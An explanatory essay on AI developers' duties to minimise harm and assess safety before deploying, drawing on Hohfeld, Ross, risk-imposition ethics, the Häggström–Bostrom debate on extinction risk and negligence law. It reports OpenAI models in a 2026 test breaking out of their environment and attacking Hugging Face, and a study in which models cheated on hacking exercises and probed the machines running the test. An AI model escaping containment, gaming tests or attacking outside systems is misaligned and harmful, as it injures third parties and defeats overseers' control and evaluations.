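# AI developers' duties to minimise harm and assess safety, and their permission to deploy

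## Duties, privileges and risk in AI development

An AI developer is an organisation that trains an AI model and decides on its use and release. Writers on AI ethics, law and policy often say developers have two duties: to minimise the harm their models do, and to assess thoroughly whether those models are safe. Both duties affect a developer's freedom to deploy a model, which means putting it to real use within the company, offering it as a service to customers, or publishing it for anyone to run. The stakes are highest with frontier models, the general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. A model that can write software, operate a computer and carry out long plans can also do damage in places nobody anticipated.

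For now, AI developers often have to judge for themselves what they owe, to whom, and what they are free to do, before any court or regulator has ruled on the matter. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the existing regulation of model development before release "anemic". In American tort law, which makes people compensate those they wrongfully injure, he finds that the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers is ordinary negligence, the failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable injury. He also observes that society depends heavily on developers to find out what the risks are.

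### Where harm can arise

Development starts with training. The developer adjusts a modern model's weights, the vast array of numbers that make it up, by running enormous amounts of text through the model and then rewarding it for solving problems. This determines what the model will be able to do and how it will tend to behave, and it produces a file worth stealing. Most of the harm to outsiders comes after this stage.

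A developer's internal use of a model, including testing, can injure people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, broke out of it and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but it happened without a release or a customer. Ramakrishnan points out that products liability, the special regime for defective goods, generally does not cover harm from a model that the developer has neither sold nor distributed, whereas negligence can.

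When a developer releases a model as a service, users send it requests through a website or a programming interface, and the weights stay with the developer. The developer can watch for suspicious requests, ask users to prove their age or profession, retrain the model to fix flaws, and cut off users' access. According to Ramakrishnan, none of these measures is reliable, but together they give substantial protection.

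A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all control over it. Anyone can download the weights and, with modest skill and a little further training, remove the safeguards. The developer can no longer monitor or correct the model, and cannot undo the release. Testing before release is also less reliable, because people sometimes discover the best ways of drawing out a model's abilities only after they have the weights. Open weights do have a real benefit, since they let outside researchers do kinds of safety work that a hosted service does not permit. Still, a developer that has misjudged the risks can mostly do nothing about it after publishing the weights, whereas it could act if it offered the model only as a service.

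### An invented example

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent, a model that acts through software by opening files, running commands and logging in to other services. Customers will run 10 million sessions with it in the first year. The agent could damage the computer system of an outsider, meaning a person or firm that is neither the developer nor a customer and never agreed to anything. Each incident causes an average loss of $200,000.

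The missing number is the chance, *p*, that any one session ends this way. The expected number of incidents in the year is 10,000,000 × *p*, and the expected loss is that number times $200,000. If *p* is one in a million, the developer should expect about ten damaged systems and $2 million in losses. Those figures rise to a hundred systems and $20 million if *p* is one in 100,000. In either case, a team that tested the agent in a thousand sessions would very probably see nothing wrong.

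### Hohfeld's pairs

Whether the developer has a "right" to release this agent depends on what "right" means. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld thought the word had misled lawyers for centuries because it covers several different things. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) separated these and matched each with the position of the other person, so that each pair describes one relation from both sides. Kramer (2025), in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights*, gives the standard illustration: if John has a claim that Mary pay him £100, then Mary owes John a duty to pay him £100, and vice versa.

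Three of the pairs do most of the work in a model release.

| One party has | The other party has | In the release of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A duty: it must do something, or refrain | A claim that it do so | The developer must take care not to damage the outsider's system; the outsider has a claim to that care |
| A privilege: it has no duty to refrain | A no-claim (Hohfeld wrote "no-right") | The developer may release the agent; a rival that will lose sales has no claim that it hold back |
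| A power: it can change someone's duties, claims or privileges | A liability: its position is open to that change | The outsider can invite the developer to attack its system as a test, and so end the developer's duty to keep out |

A firm needs no contract with an AI developer to have a claim that the developer leave its computers alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) explains that owning a computer gives the owner a claim against every other person that they leave it alone, and a privilege to use it, but no privilege to use it to hack into someone else's. So even a developer that owns every server its agent runs on gains no privilege from that ownership to have the agent hack into another firm's systems.

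Privileges hold between particular parties. In Hohfeld's example, a man who owns a shrimp salad contracts with one acquaintance never to eat it. He loses the privilege of eating it as regards that acquaintance but keeps it as regards everybody else. Similarly, a developer that has promised a business partner not to release the agent before an outside audit has no privilege as regards that partner to release it unaudited, though it may still have that privilege as regards a rival.

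A privilege also doesn't give its holder a claim to other people's cooperation. The owners of a salad might tell a guest that he may eat it if he can get it, without promising to let him have it. He would then wrong nobody by eating it, but he would have no claim against the owners if they kept it from him. Hohfeld criticised the English judge Lord Lindley for confusing privileges with claims in *Quinn v. Leathem*. Lindley started from a man's liberty to deal with others, called it a right, and concluded that everyone had a general duty not to obstruct it. Arguing that a developer has a right to release its model, and that cloud companies must therefore host it, risks the same mistake. Cloud companies may have a duty to host the model, but that requires a separate argument.

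Any release that comes with terms of service involves powers. Hohfeld described a landowner who posts a letter offering to sell his land for $10,000. Until the offer lapses or he withdraws it, the recipient has the power to bind him by accepting. A developer that publishes an offer of service gives each prospective customer much the same power. The party making the offer is under a "liability", which here means only that someone else can change its legal position. In everyday legal use, the word means having to pay for damage, as it does in "strict liability", which is responsibility for harm regardless of care. In a fourth pair, immunity and disability, one party *cannot* change another's position. A developer without an immunity can lose its freedom to release if the legislature passes a statute.

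### Holding a privilege and a duty of care together

A developer can, without contradiction, be free to release an agent and also have a duty about releasing it. Hohfeld explained that a privilege cancels only the duty with exactly the opposite content. If a landowner contracts with a neighbour to walk onto his own land, he has both a privilege of entering and a duty to enter. He cannot, towards the same neighbour, have both a privilege of entering and a duty to stay off.

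A privilege to release the agent is the opposite of a duty not to release it. A duty to take care in releasing it has different content, so the developer can hold that duty along with the privilege. Similarly, a driving licence permits someone to drive without removing their duty to drive carefully. Hohfeld also quotes an English judge who explained that a man said to have a "perfect right" to fire off a gun has only a liberty to fire it so long as he infringes nobody's rights in doing so.

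The developer has a privilege to release the agent only if it does so with care. That usually leaves plenty of room, since the developer can restrict what the agent may access, add monitoring, or begin with a few thousand users. But if no available way of releasing the agent would count as careful, the duty of care requires the same conduct as a duty not to release, and the developer no longer has the privilege, even though nobody has revoked it. The published-weights case comes closest to this, because so many of the usual precautions depend on keeping control of the model. Hohfeld knew of privileges that depend on conditions from the law of libel, where malice extinguishes a "conditional privilege" to make a damaging statement. Similarly, a conditional permission to deploy leaves the developer free to deploy for as long as it meets stated conditions for managing the risk.

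Hohfeld's scheme describes the form that claims take but does not settle who has which claims, and law and morality may answer that question differently. Ramakrishnan imagines a case in which a developer's negligence leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer. Under established American doctrine, the consumer probably has no negligence claim against the developer, because the law imposes a duty to guard against purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. Most people would still say that the developer has wronged the consumer, and explaining why requires moral philosophy.

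### Prima facie duties and total outcomes

The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) held that there are several basic duties, with no single principle underlying them. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* (2023) lists seven: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, repaying benefits, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself, and not harming others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts only five as basic, leaving out justice and self-improvement. Ross called them *prima facie* duties but regretted the phrase, because it suggests that they might only appear to be duties. He meant that each always carries some weight but can be outweighed by another in a particular case. The weightiest duty in that case is the person's actual duty, or "duty proper".

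Several of these duties would bear on releasing the agent. The likely benefit to customers counts in favour. If the developer has publicly committed to finishing certain tests first, the duty to keep promises counts against releasing early. The duty not to harm also applies, because the agent could put outsiders' systems at risk. Ross offered no formula for combining these duties. *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory* quotes his instruction to "study the situation as fully as I can" and then form a considered opinion, which is never more than an opinion. So Ross makes a modest requirement to investigate part of moral judgement itself. He also leaves a good deal to the judgement of whoever is deciding, which is uncomfortable when a company with a launch date has a reason to favour release.

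Ross held that not harming people is more pressing than doing good to them, and that it takes a substantial net benefit to justify a harm. Ideal utilitarianism, by contrast, holds that an act is right if it produces at least as much surplus good as any other act open to the person. Suppose that *p* is one in 100,000, so that outsiders' expected loss is $20 million, that the agent brings everyone else $21 million of benefit, and that money is a fair measure of good here. If the only choices are to release the agent or to shelve it, the ideal utilitarian releases it, for a net gain of $1 million. Ross's ranking of the duties favours shelving it, because the benefit barely exceeds the harm and the harm falls on people who had no part in the bargain.

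The contrast between utilitarianism and Ross's view is easy to exaggerate. A sensible utilitarian would look for a third option, such as a month's delay to fix the worst fault, and might well find one better than both. Ross also cared about outcomes and counted doing good as a duty, but he rejected the idea that other people matter morally only as possible beneficiaries. On his view it also matters what the developer has promised and whom it has already injured, so one release can be right and another wrong even if both produce the same total good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ross applies the demand for a *substantial* benefit to intentional harm. The developer intends no harm, so how much of the extra weight given to avoiding harm applies to its decision is open to argument.

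### Three grounds for a duty not to harm

Ross thought the basic duties were self-evident, but that gives someone who doubts them little reason to accept them. Other philosophers try to derive the duty not to harm from something more fundamental.

Kant asked whether the rule behind an act could hold as a law for everyone. His best-known case is lying to escape a difficulty. If everybody did it, nobody would believe such lies, and telling them would gain nothing. A rule of damaging other people's computer systems whenever it is advantageous seems to fail in a similar way, since an agent that works through those systems is useful only while they mostly function. Ross accepted that harm and lying are generally wrong but thought Kant too rigid for allowing no exceptions, even for a lie that saves a friend from a murderer.

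Contractualists, most famously T. M. Scanlon, ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. An outsider who loses $200,000 so that a stranger's product can ship a little earlier has a strong objection to any principle that allows this. On Scanlon's version, the developer can answer that objection only by identifying an individual with an at least equally serious complaint against a stricter principle, not by adding up small conveniences across millions of users.

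Rule-consequentialists such as Brad Hooker ask which rules would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them, and then judge acts by those rules. A rule that let every firm harm outsiders whenever it estimated that the total benefits exceeded the harms would probably have bad results, since firms make such estimates in their own favour. On this view, the developer should not release the agent for that $1 million surplus, even if the developer's estimate is correct in this case.

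All three arguments are clearest when one party knowingly harms another. On the day of release, though, the developer has harmed nobody, and it cannot know which outsiders will be harmed or whether any will be. It does impose a risk of harm on each of them. But a duty never to impose risk would forbid practically everything, because every act carries some risk to somebody.

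## Deciding which risks may be imposed on other people

Some risks are wrong to impose however careful the developer is, and it makes sense to rule those out before working on safeguards for the rest. A right against all risk would forbid ordinary life, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis, though Steigleder grants in *Risk and Rights* that such a right seems at first to follow from the right not to be harmed.

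Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, uses a toaster to illustrate the problem with a right against every risk. There is a tiny chance, perhaps one in several billion, that using a toaster starts a fire that kills the neighbour, so if the neighbour has such a right, nobody may make toast.

Giving up the right altogether doesn't work either. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, the chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. The player has caused no injury or fear. Yet the player's enjoyment, however great, couldn't justify the act, a bystander could rightly use force to stop it, and a court could fairly punish the player. Smith takes these as signs that the player infringed the stranger's rights. An adequate account therefore has to forbid the roulette while still allowing the toast.

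### A limit on probability

Imposing a risk on someone can be wrong even when the risk falls below a numerical limit, such as those that regulators of dangerous industries use for risk to life. Smith describes a roulette player who picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a single bullet, and pulls the trigger on a sleeping person for fun. This is wrong, although the sleeper's chance of dying is only one in 600,000. The case counts against the view that people have a right only against risks above some limit, such as one in 500,000.

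A limit on each person's risk also fails when many people share a risk. In a case from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. If he uses the pond, the one neighbour who uses it faces a one in 1,000 chance of harm. If he uses the river, each of a million people downstream faces a one in a million chance. A limit between those figures would forbid dumping in the pond but allow dumping in the river, even though the chance of harming at least one person downstream is about 63% if the risks are independent.

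Most AI releases resemble the river. With *p* at one in 100,000, the invented agent will damage about 100 outside systems in the year, at $200,000 each. If it could reach ten million outside firms, any one firm's chance of damage would be one in 100,000. A limit of one in 10,000 per firm would allow the release, although some firms are practically certain to suffer damage. The release would look even safer if the same 100 incidents were spread over twice as many firms, because each firm's chance of damage would halve.

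In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) argues that the threshold approach faces serious practical problems. He concludes that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can adequately explain where the threshold lies.

### Rights that give way, and paying for harm

McCarthy keeps the right against all risk but allows good reasons to outweigh it. Someone who will die without a drug may take it from another person's stockpile, even though this infringes the owner's rights. On this view, making toast also infringes the neighbour's right but is permissible. Smith objects that this makes rights very easy to outweigh, because wanting toast is an extremely trivial reason.

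McCarthy also has to explain why playing roulette with 100,000 revolvers is worse than making toast, and he appeals to intention. The player means to impose a risk, whereas the person making toast merely foresees one. Smith replies that the act is hardly any better when the player is a man with a broken toaster who plays only because he is offered a slice of toast for it. AI developers likewise rarely intend to harm outsiders, but that doesn't settle whether they may impose the risk.

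Another option is to let people impose risks if they compensate anyone who gets hurt. Endörfer defends a version of this on contractualist grounds. Banning highly beneficial activities would be a great loss, and compensation allows a compromise between those who want the activity and those it injures. Whatever the law requires, the agent's developer could set aside $20 million and repay all 100 firms.

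Holm finds serious practical problems here too. With AI, a firm might never learn whose agent damaged its system. Money may also be a poor remedy, for instance if the system belonged to a hospital and patients died while it was down. Hayenhjelm's *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a limit that addresses this, namely that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what could realistically be repaired. A developer can apply that limit without a precise probability, which helps when nobody has one. It has to ask what the worst plausible damage would be and whether anyone could repair it. Imposing a risk of human extinction would clearly exceed the limit, because nobody would be left to compensate.

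### Fair exchange and justification to each person

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk, much like Ross's *prima facie* duties. The right gives way if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Traffic meets this condition because drivers endanger one another but nearly everyone is better off for having roads. Toast meets it too, because the neighbours impose similar risks when they cook. Roulette fails, however many revolvers there are, because the sleeping people gain nothing from a practice of shooting at them.

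Hansson's test applies to each exposed person, so the agent's $21 million of benefit to other people cannot by itself justify the $20 million of expected losses to outsiders. An outside firm might still gain from having AI agents in the economy, through cheaper software or faster services. The result depends largely on how widely one defines the "system". If it includes all technological progress, almost any release passes, but if it includes only this agent, hardly any outsider gains. A developer has an obvious motive to define it widely. It would be fairer to count only the gains that outsiders would lose if developers stopped making releases of this kind.

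Contractualists also look at each person separately, but they disagree about whether to do so before or after the harm occurs. Before the release, each of the ten million firms faces a one in 100,000 chance of losing $200,000, an expected loss of $2. A modest benefit to somebody else would outweigh a complaint of that size. Afterwards, 100 firms have each lost $200,000, and small conveniences to customers do not outweigh a complaint about a loss that large.

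In *The Luckless and the Doomed*, Holm (2018) defends judging from the later standpoint as a viable option, though he accepts that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities. Smith argues that the earlier standpoint has the opposite weakness. It scales each complaint by the probability of harm, so it fails in the same cases as a probability limit. A developer that relies on the $2 figure should at least expect the 100 firms to reject its reasoning. If it has promised to repay them, the two standpoints differ much less.

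### Whether harm would be a normal outcome

Smith's own solution is to redefine "high risk" so that the less special explanation a harm would need, the higher its risk. He holds that people have a right against risks that are high in this sense. If the roulette player kills the sleeper, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and this one was as normal as any other. If making toast kills the neighbour, the explanation will involve faulty wiring, a gas leak or something else out of the ordinary. Adding revolvers lowers the probability of death, but a death would need no more explanation than before.

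Spreading a risk over many people does not make each person's risk low either. If it would be normal for somebody in a group to suffer harm, then in some normal course of events a particular person suffers it. That person is at high risk, and so is everyone else in the group if they are all in the same position.

Smith acknowledges a drawback of the account. Suppose a high fence and penalties for trespassing keep people away from the river. Each injury would then need a special explanation, such as why the victim climbed the fence. But if enough people lived nearby, the chance that somebody gets hurt could still be 63%. Dumping the chemical there might infringe nobody's right against risk, even though dumping it in the pond would. Many people will find that hard to accept. Smith notes that one can recognise both a right against a high probability of harm and a right against harm that would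 be a normal outcome. For a developer, recognising both seems wiser than recognising only one, because an agent used ten million times will cause many freak accidents, and those will harm outsiders too.

Whether an outcome is normal depends on how one describes the act, and Smith leaves open how much the description should include. If a customer runs an office tool and it attacks a stranger's server, the attack needs explaining. It needs much less explaining if the developer released an agent of a kind that breaks out of its test environment and attacks other companies, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026. So once a developer has seen such behaviour in testing, it can no longer treat the resulting harm as a freak event. Its test results affect what it may do to outsiders even if its estimate of *p* stays the same.

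### Risks that never turn into harm

In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving taxis that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted "to be part of their beta test". *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) holds that the trial wronged the family even though the cars never injured them.

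The two philosophers review several explanations of how imposing a risk on someone can wrong them even if they are never harmed. Aaron James appeals to people's interest in controlling the dangers they face. Rahul Kumar thinks that a drunk driver who hits nobody still wrongs other road users, because they were entitled to expect drivers to keep the risk within acceptable limits. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap in someone's path, which leaves them fewer safe routes even if they never step in it. Maria Paola Ferretti also focuses on lost options, which she considers a loss of freedom.

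Maheshwari and Nyholm think each of these views is partly right but leaves out the power one party has over the other. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes still isn't free, because the master could change his mind at any moment. Similarly, a company dominates people if it can decide, without effective checks, how safe they are, and they cannot avoid or contest its decision.

If that is right, a developer can wrong outsiders with a release that turns out to be harmless, and it can lessen the wrong by submitting to rules that outsiders know about and can enforce, even if those rules don't make harm less likely. But domination can't be the whole explanation, because nobody minds having little say over the fire risk from a neighbour's toaster. The size of the risk and the reason for imposing it must matter as well.

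Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) offer a practical way to look for such relationships by asking, for any risk, who makes the decision, who benefits and who is exposed. For the agent, the answers are roughly as follows.

| Party | What it decides | What it gains | What it is exposed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether and when to release, and with what safeguards | Revenue | Lawsuits and a damaged reputation |
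| Customer | Whether to use the agent, and for what | The agent's work | Damage to its own files and accounts |
| Outside firm | Nothing | Perhaps cheaper services | Damage to its systems |
| Regulator with power to stop the release | Whether it may go ahead | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

The customer and the outside firm are in very different positions. Douglas and colleagues draw the same contrast with robotaxis. A passenger depends on the company but has chosen to ride, and the company is accountable to its passengers. Other road users haven't chosen to be exposed to the cars and can do little to keep them off their streets, short of campaigning for a ban. In their view, the company dominates those road users but not its passengers. A developer that points to its customers' acceptance of the terms of service therefore hasn't addressed the stronger complaint, which belongs to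 people who never agreed to those terms.

A party that makes a decision and gains from it has less reason to hold back when someone else bears the risk. A guarantee can partly correct this. Douglas and colleagues mention Microsoft's promise to pay the legal costs of customers whose work with some of its AI tools infringes copyright, which moves the risk back to the company that made the decisions. That promise covers users, but a developer could make a similar one to outsiders. Its willingness to do so would give some indication of how much it trusts its own estimate of *p*.

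### Risking everyone's life

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi with a family of three in the back, stopped at a bridge that has started to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's then-upcoming decision on whether to release GPT-5. He worried that an AI system might take control of the world from humans and possibly kill them all.

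He admits that the cases differ. GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes. But it put eight billion lives at stake rather than four, nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability of disaster, and the taxi driver asked first. OpenAI has since released GPT-5, and no such catastrophe followed. That is only weak evidence about how large the risk was, because a gamble with a 2% chance of disaster turns out fine 98 times in 100.

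Häggström would accept a risk of 10⁻³⁰, which he thinks is smaller than the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing a street. He is warier of a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Still, he does not treat the calculation as decisive. It multiplies a very small number by a very large one, and decision theorists have long disagreed about whether such calculations should guide action. If they always did, a large enough prize or disaster could determine every choice, however unlikely it was.

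The figure would be much larger if it included future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth, which would raise the expected deaths from 8,000 to 10 billion. Häggström has some sympathy for counting them but now regards it as an impractical detour, because the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in return for what AI might bring. He put his own at 2%, reasoning that plenty of other things threaten humanity and AI might save it from some of them. Häggström declines to name his own figure but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages.

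He concedes that others may dispute that judgement, but thinks developers must show before deployment that the risk is small, and believes their current tests cannot do this. The case for putting the burden of proof on developers holds up even for someone who thinks his estimate is much too high. The developer chooses to act, holds most of the evidence and collects the revenue, so it is fair for uncertainty to count against release. In practice, uncertainty has often counted in favour of release. Häggström notes that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report described the model as "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and acknowledged that fully characterising these risks would take further research.

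### How small risks accumulate

Aaronson's 2% was for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model, because the risks add up. If each release has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe and the releases are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 35 releases,

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51

so catastrophe is slightly more likely than not. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each would have to stay below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

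A single developer can easily miss this. Suppose that five companies make seven releases each. Each company would calculate a total risk of 13% from its own releases, while the public faces 51% from all of them. Even if every company keeps every model within the limit, the public can still face a total risk that no company would have defended openly.

The 51% total depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. If the only real danger is a flaw common to all these models, either the first release is fatal or none is, and the total stays at 2%. Surviving many releases is also some evidence that the next similar model is safe, but it is much weaker evidence about a more capable one, and the risk per release could well rise as models improve. The true total might therefore be higher or lower than 51%. Either way, a developer that has decided what risk of catastrophe is tolerable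 needs to divide it over all the releases it expects to make and leave room for other companies' releases.

### What consent can and cannot do

In medicine, a patient's informed consent can make a serious risk acceptable. Häggström doubts that the idea applies to technologies that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, no large project would go ahead. According to Hansson, anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out.

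Häggström asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he says it is reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. No existing institution could collect such consent, so for now the requirement would work much like a ban.

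A majority vote would not make the risk voluntary for the minority. In Hohfeld's terms, people have the power to release a developer from the duty it owes them, but not from the duty it owes their neighbours. A fair vote could still answer the complaint about domination, because the decision would no longer rest with a company that is accountable to hardly any of the people it endangers.

### When delay also costs lives

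Bostrom (2026), whose earlier work made many people worry about extinction, makes the best case against so much caution. He points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence might find cures for most of these causes. He therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

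His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If it succeeds, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that it kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

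which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success would bring only 20 extra years, the cut-off falls to 33%. These figures show when average life expectancy goes up, which is not the same as showing that the risk is acceptable. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot, as Bostrom himself remarks.

He then lets the developer wait while safety research lowers the risk. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted on an online forum gives the best delays for many combinations of assumptions. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is only eight months. Waiting a year makes the launch about two percentage points safer, but this gain is nearly cancelled out because about 2.5% of people die in that year and lose what would have been an 80% chance of success, a loss of about two points.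 If the risk starts at 50%, there is more to gain from waiting, and the best delay is a little over nine years.

The results depend on assumptions about people's preferences. With a 50% risk that research cannot reduce, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once, but if people care 3% less about each further year into the future, the best choice is never to launch.

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should move quickly until they have a sufficiently capable system, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, because he expects research to progress fastest when it can study the actual system. A company with a lead over its rivals could pause on its own. He is more wary of government-imposed pauses, which might last too long or drive the work to less scrupulous developers. He also says that his analysis does not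 by itself support any particular policy.

Häggström objects that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not address consent. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that launching anyway, on the ground that they misunderstand their own interests, would be extreme paternalism. A commenter on the forum version said that the paper's surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes. In his reply, Bostrom agreed that a patient would make the final decision, and said that one can analyse the trade-offs to inform a choice without settling who should make it.

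That reply is reasonable, but it makes the surgery analogy much less useful than it seemed. A surgical patient bears the risk, stands to benefit and makes the final decision, whereas a developer launching superintelligence would decide for eight billion people and make money if the launch went ahead.

Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Suppose two people would each gain 20 years from a successful launch, one has 8 years left and the other has 60, and the risk of death is 50%. Launching raises the older person's life expectancy from 8 years to 14 and lowers the younger person's from 60 to 40. If there are four such older people for every younger one, total life expectancy rises, so anyone who maximises expected welfare will launch. *Risk Ethics* explains that this method can always justify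 a loss to one person by a large enough gain to others.

A contractualist would compare the individual complaints instead. The younger person would lose 20 expected years if the developer launched, and each older person would lose 6 if it cancelled, so the younger person has the stronger complaint. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might still side with the older people, since they have so little time left. Ross's view also favours the younger person, because the developer would kill people by launching, whereas by waiting it would fail to save people from illnesses it did not cause.

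Bostrom shows that refusing all risk from AI forever would itself do terrible harm, but his argument gives a single developer much less licence than it may seem to. The benefits he counts come from a superintelligence that works, so a company cannot use the 170,000 deaths a day that superintelligence might prevent to justify the dangers of a somewhat better office agent. Even where the benefits might be real, a company cannot justify itself to the people it would endanger if it has no mandate from them and cannot show that the risk of extinction is small. It should not impose that risk until the evidence changes.

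The invented agent is different because the losses are limited, the developer can repay them, and outsiders may gain something from the wider use of such tools. The calculation should therefore include the cost of delay, which is often small. If the developer releases the agent today, the net gain over the year is only $1 million. If it first spends a month on work that halves *p*, it gives up a twelfth of the $21 million benefit. Over the remaining eleven months, the agent then brings in $19.25 million against about $9.2 million of losses, a net gain of about $10 million.

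## Deciding how far harm must be reduced

Halving *p* with a month's work is easy to justify. But the hypothetical agent would still damage about 50 outside systems in a full year. A duty to "minimise" harm seems to require a further reduction, though how large depends on what "minimise" means.

### What "minimise" can mean

Taken literally, minimising harm means causing none. A developer could be sure of that only by not building the model, since even an unreleased model might harm someone during testing, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, warns its inspectors not to expect zero harm from any industry. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the risk from an activity never disappears entirely unless the activity stops. A literal duty to minimise harm therefore leads to the same paralysis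 as a right against all risk. There may be models that nobody should build, but the case against building them has to rest on how dangerous they are.

On another reading, the developer should minimise total harm, whoever causes it. Suppose the agent also repairs security holes that criminals would have used against 150 outside firms. It damages 100 systems itself, so releasing it lowers the total by 50. On this reading the developer must release it, and would be at fault for refusing to build it.

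Suppose the developer could learn how to prevent 80 of the 100 incidents by secretly running the agent on ten firms' live systems and watching it fail. The trouble with this reading is that it would allow the developer to harm those ten firms to spare the 80. Duty-based ethics, of which Ross's is one version, opposes this for the same reason that it forbids a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Each of the ten firms has a claim that the developer leave its systems alone, and only that firm can waive it. The extra weight Ross gives to not harming clearly applies here, because the developer would be using the ten firms' losses as a means of learning.

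Some precautions that shift risk onto other people are still acceptable. HSE gives the example of scaffold fans, platforms that catch falling objects before they hit passers-by. Scaffolders can fall while building them. HSE expects the employer to put up the fans and to control the scaffolders' risk separately. The employer should not use the fans if the scaffolders would still face more danger than the fans prevent.

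AI safeguards can shift risk too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of 23 hacking exercises, first with no instructions about cheating and then with increasingly strict ones. The strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers online towards probing the computers that ran the test. A developer that measured only the total would have missed this shift, which matters because probing other machines might harm people outside the test, while looking up an answer only spoils the result.

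The remaining reading is that the developer must take every precaution up to some limit on cost. Law and safety regulation mostly work this way, but the rules differ on where that limit lies and who has to prove it has been reached.

### Reasonable care

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew in New York Harbor retied the lines of the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, while trying to reach another barge. The lines gave way, and the *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the bargee, the man in charge of the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

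The barge's owner sued, and the court had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame for the loss. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the size *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is careless if it omits a precaution for which

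*B* < *P* × *L*

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard the barge during daylight working hours, and made it bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand offered the algebra only as a possible way to clarify the idea. He also said there could be no general rule about absent bargees, since the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour and a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". A court can therefore use the formula to identify what to compare, but must still judge the particular facts.

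For the invented agent, the expected yearly loss is *P* × *L*, or $20 million if *p* is one in 100,000. Few safeguards prevent all of a loss, so the useful comparison is between a safeguard's cost and how much it lowers the expected loss.

American negligence law already covers AI developers, and *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives hypothetical examples of harms it might cover. In one, published two years before OpenAI's models broke out of their test, a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. In another, a model told to make money hacks into bank accounts, and in a third, a criminal misuses a model that its developer never checked for misuse. Each route to harm needs its own precautions, so a developer that contains its tests well may still be careless about what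 its agent does for an honest customer.

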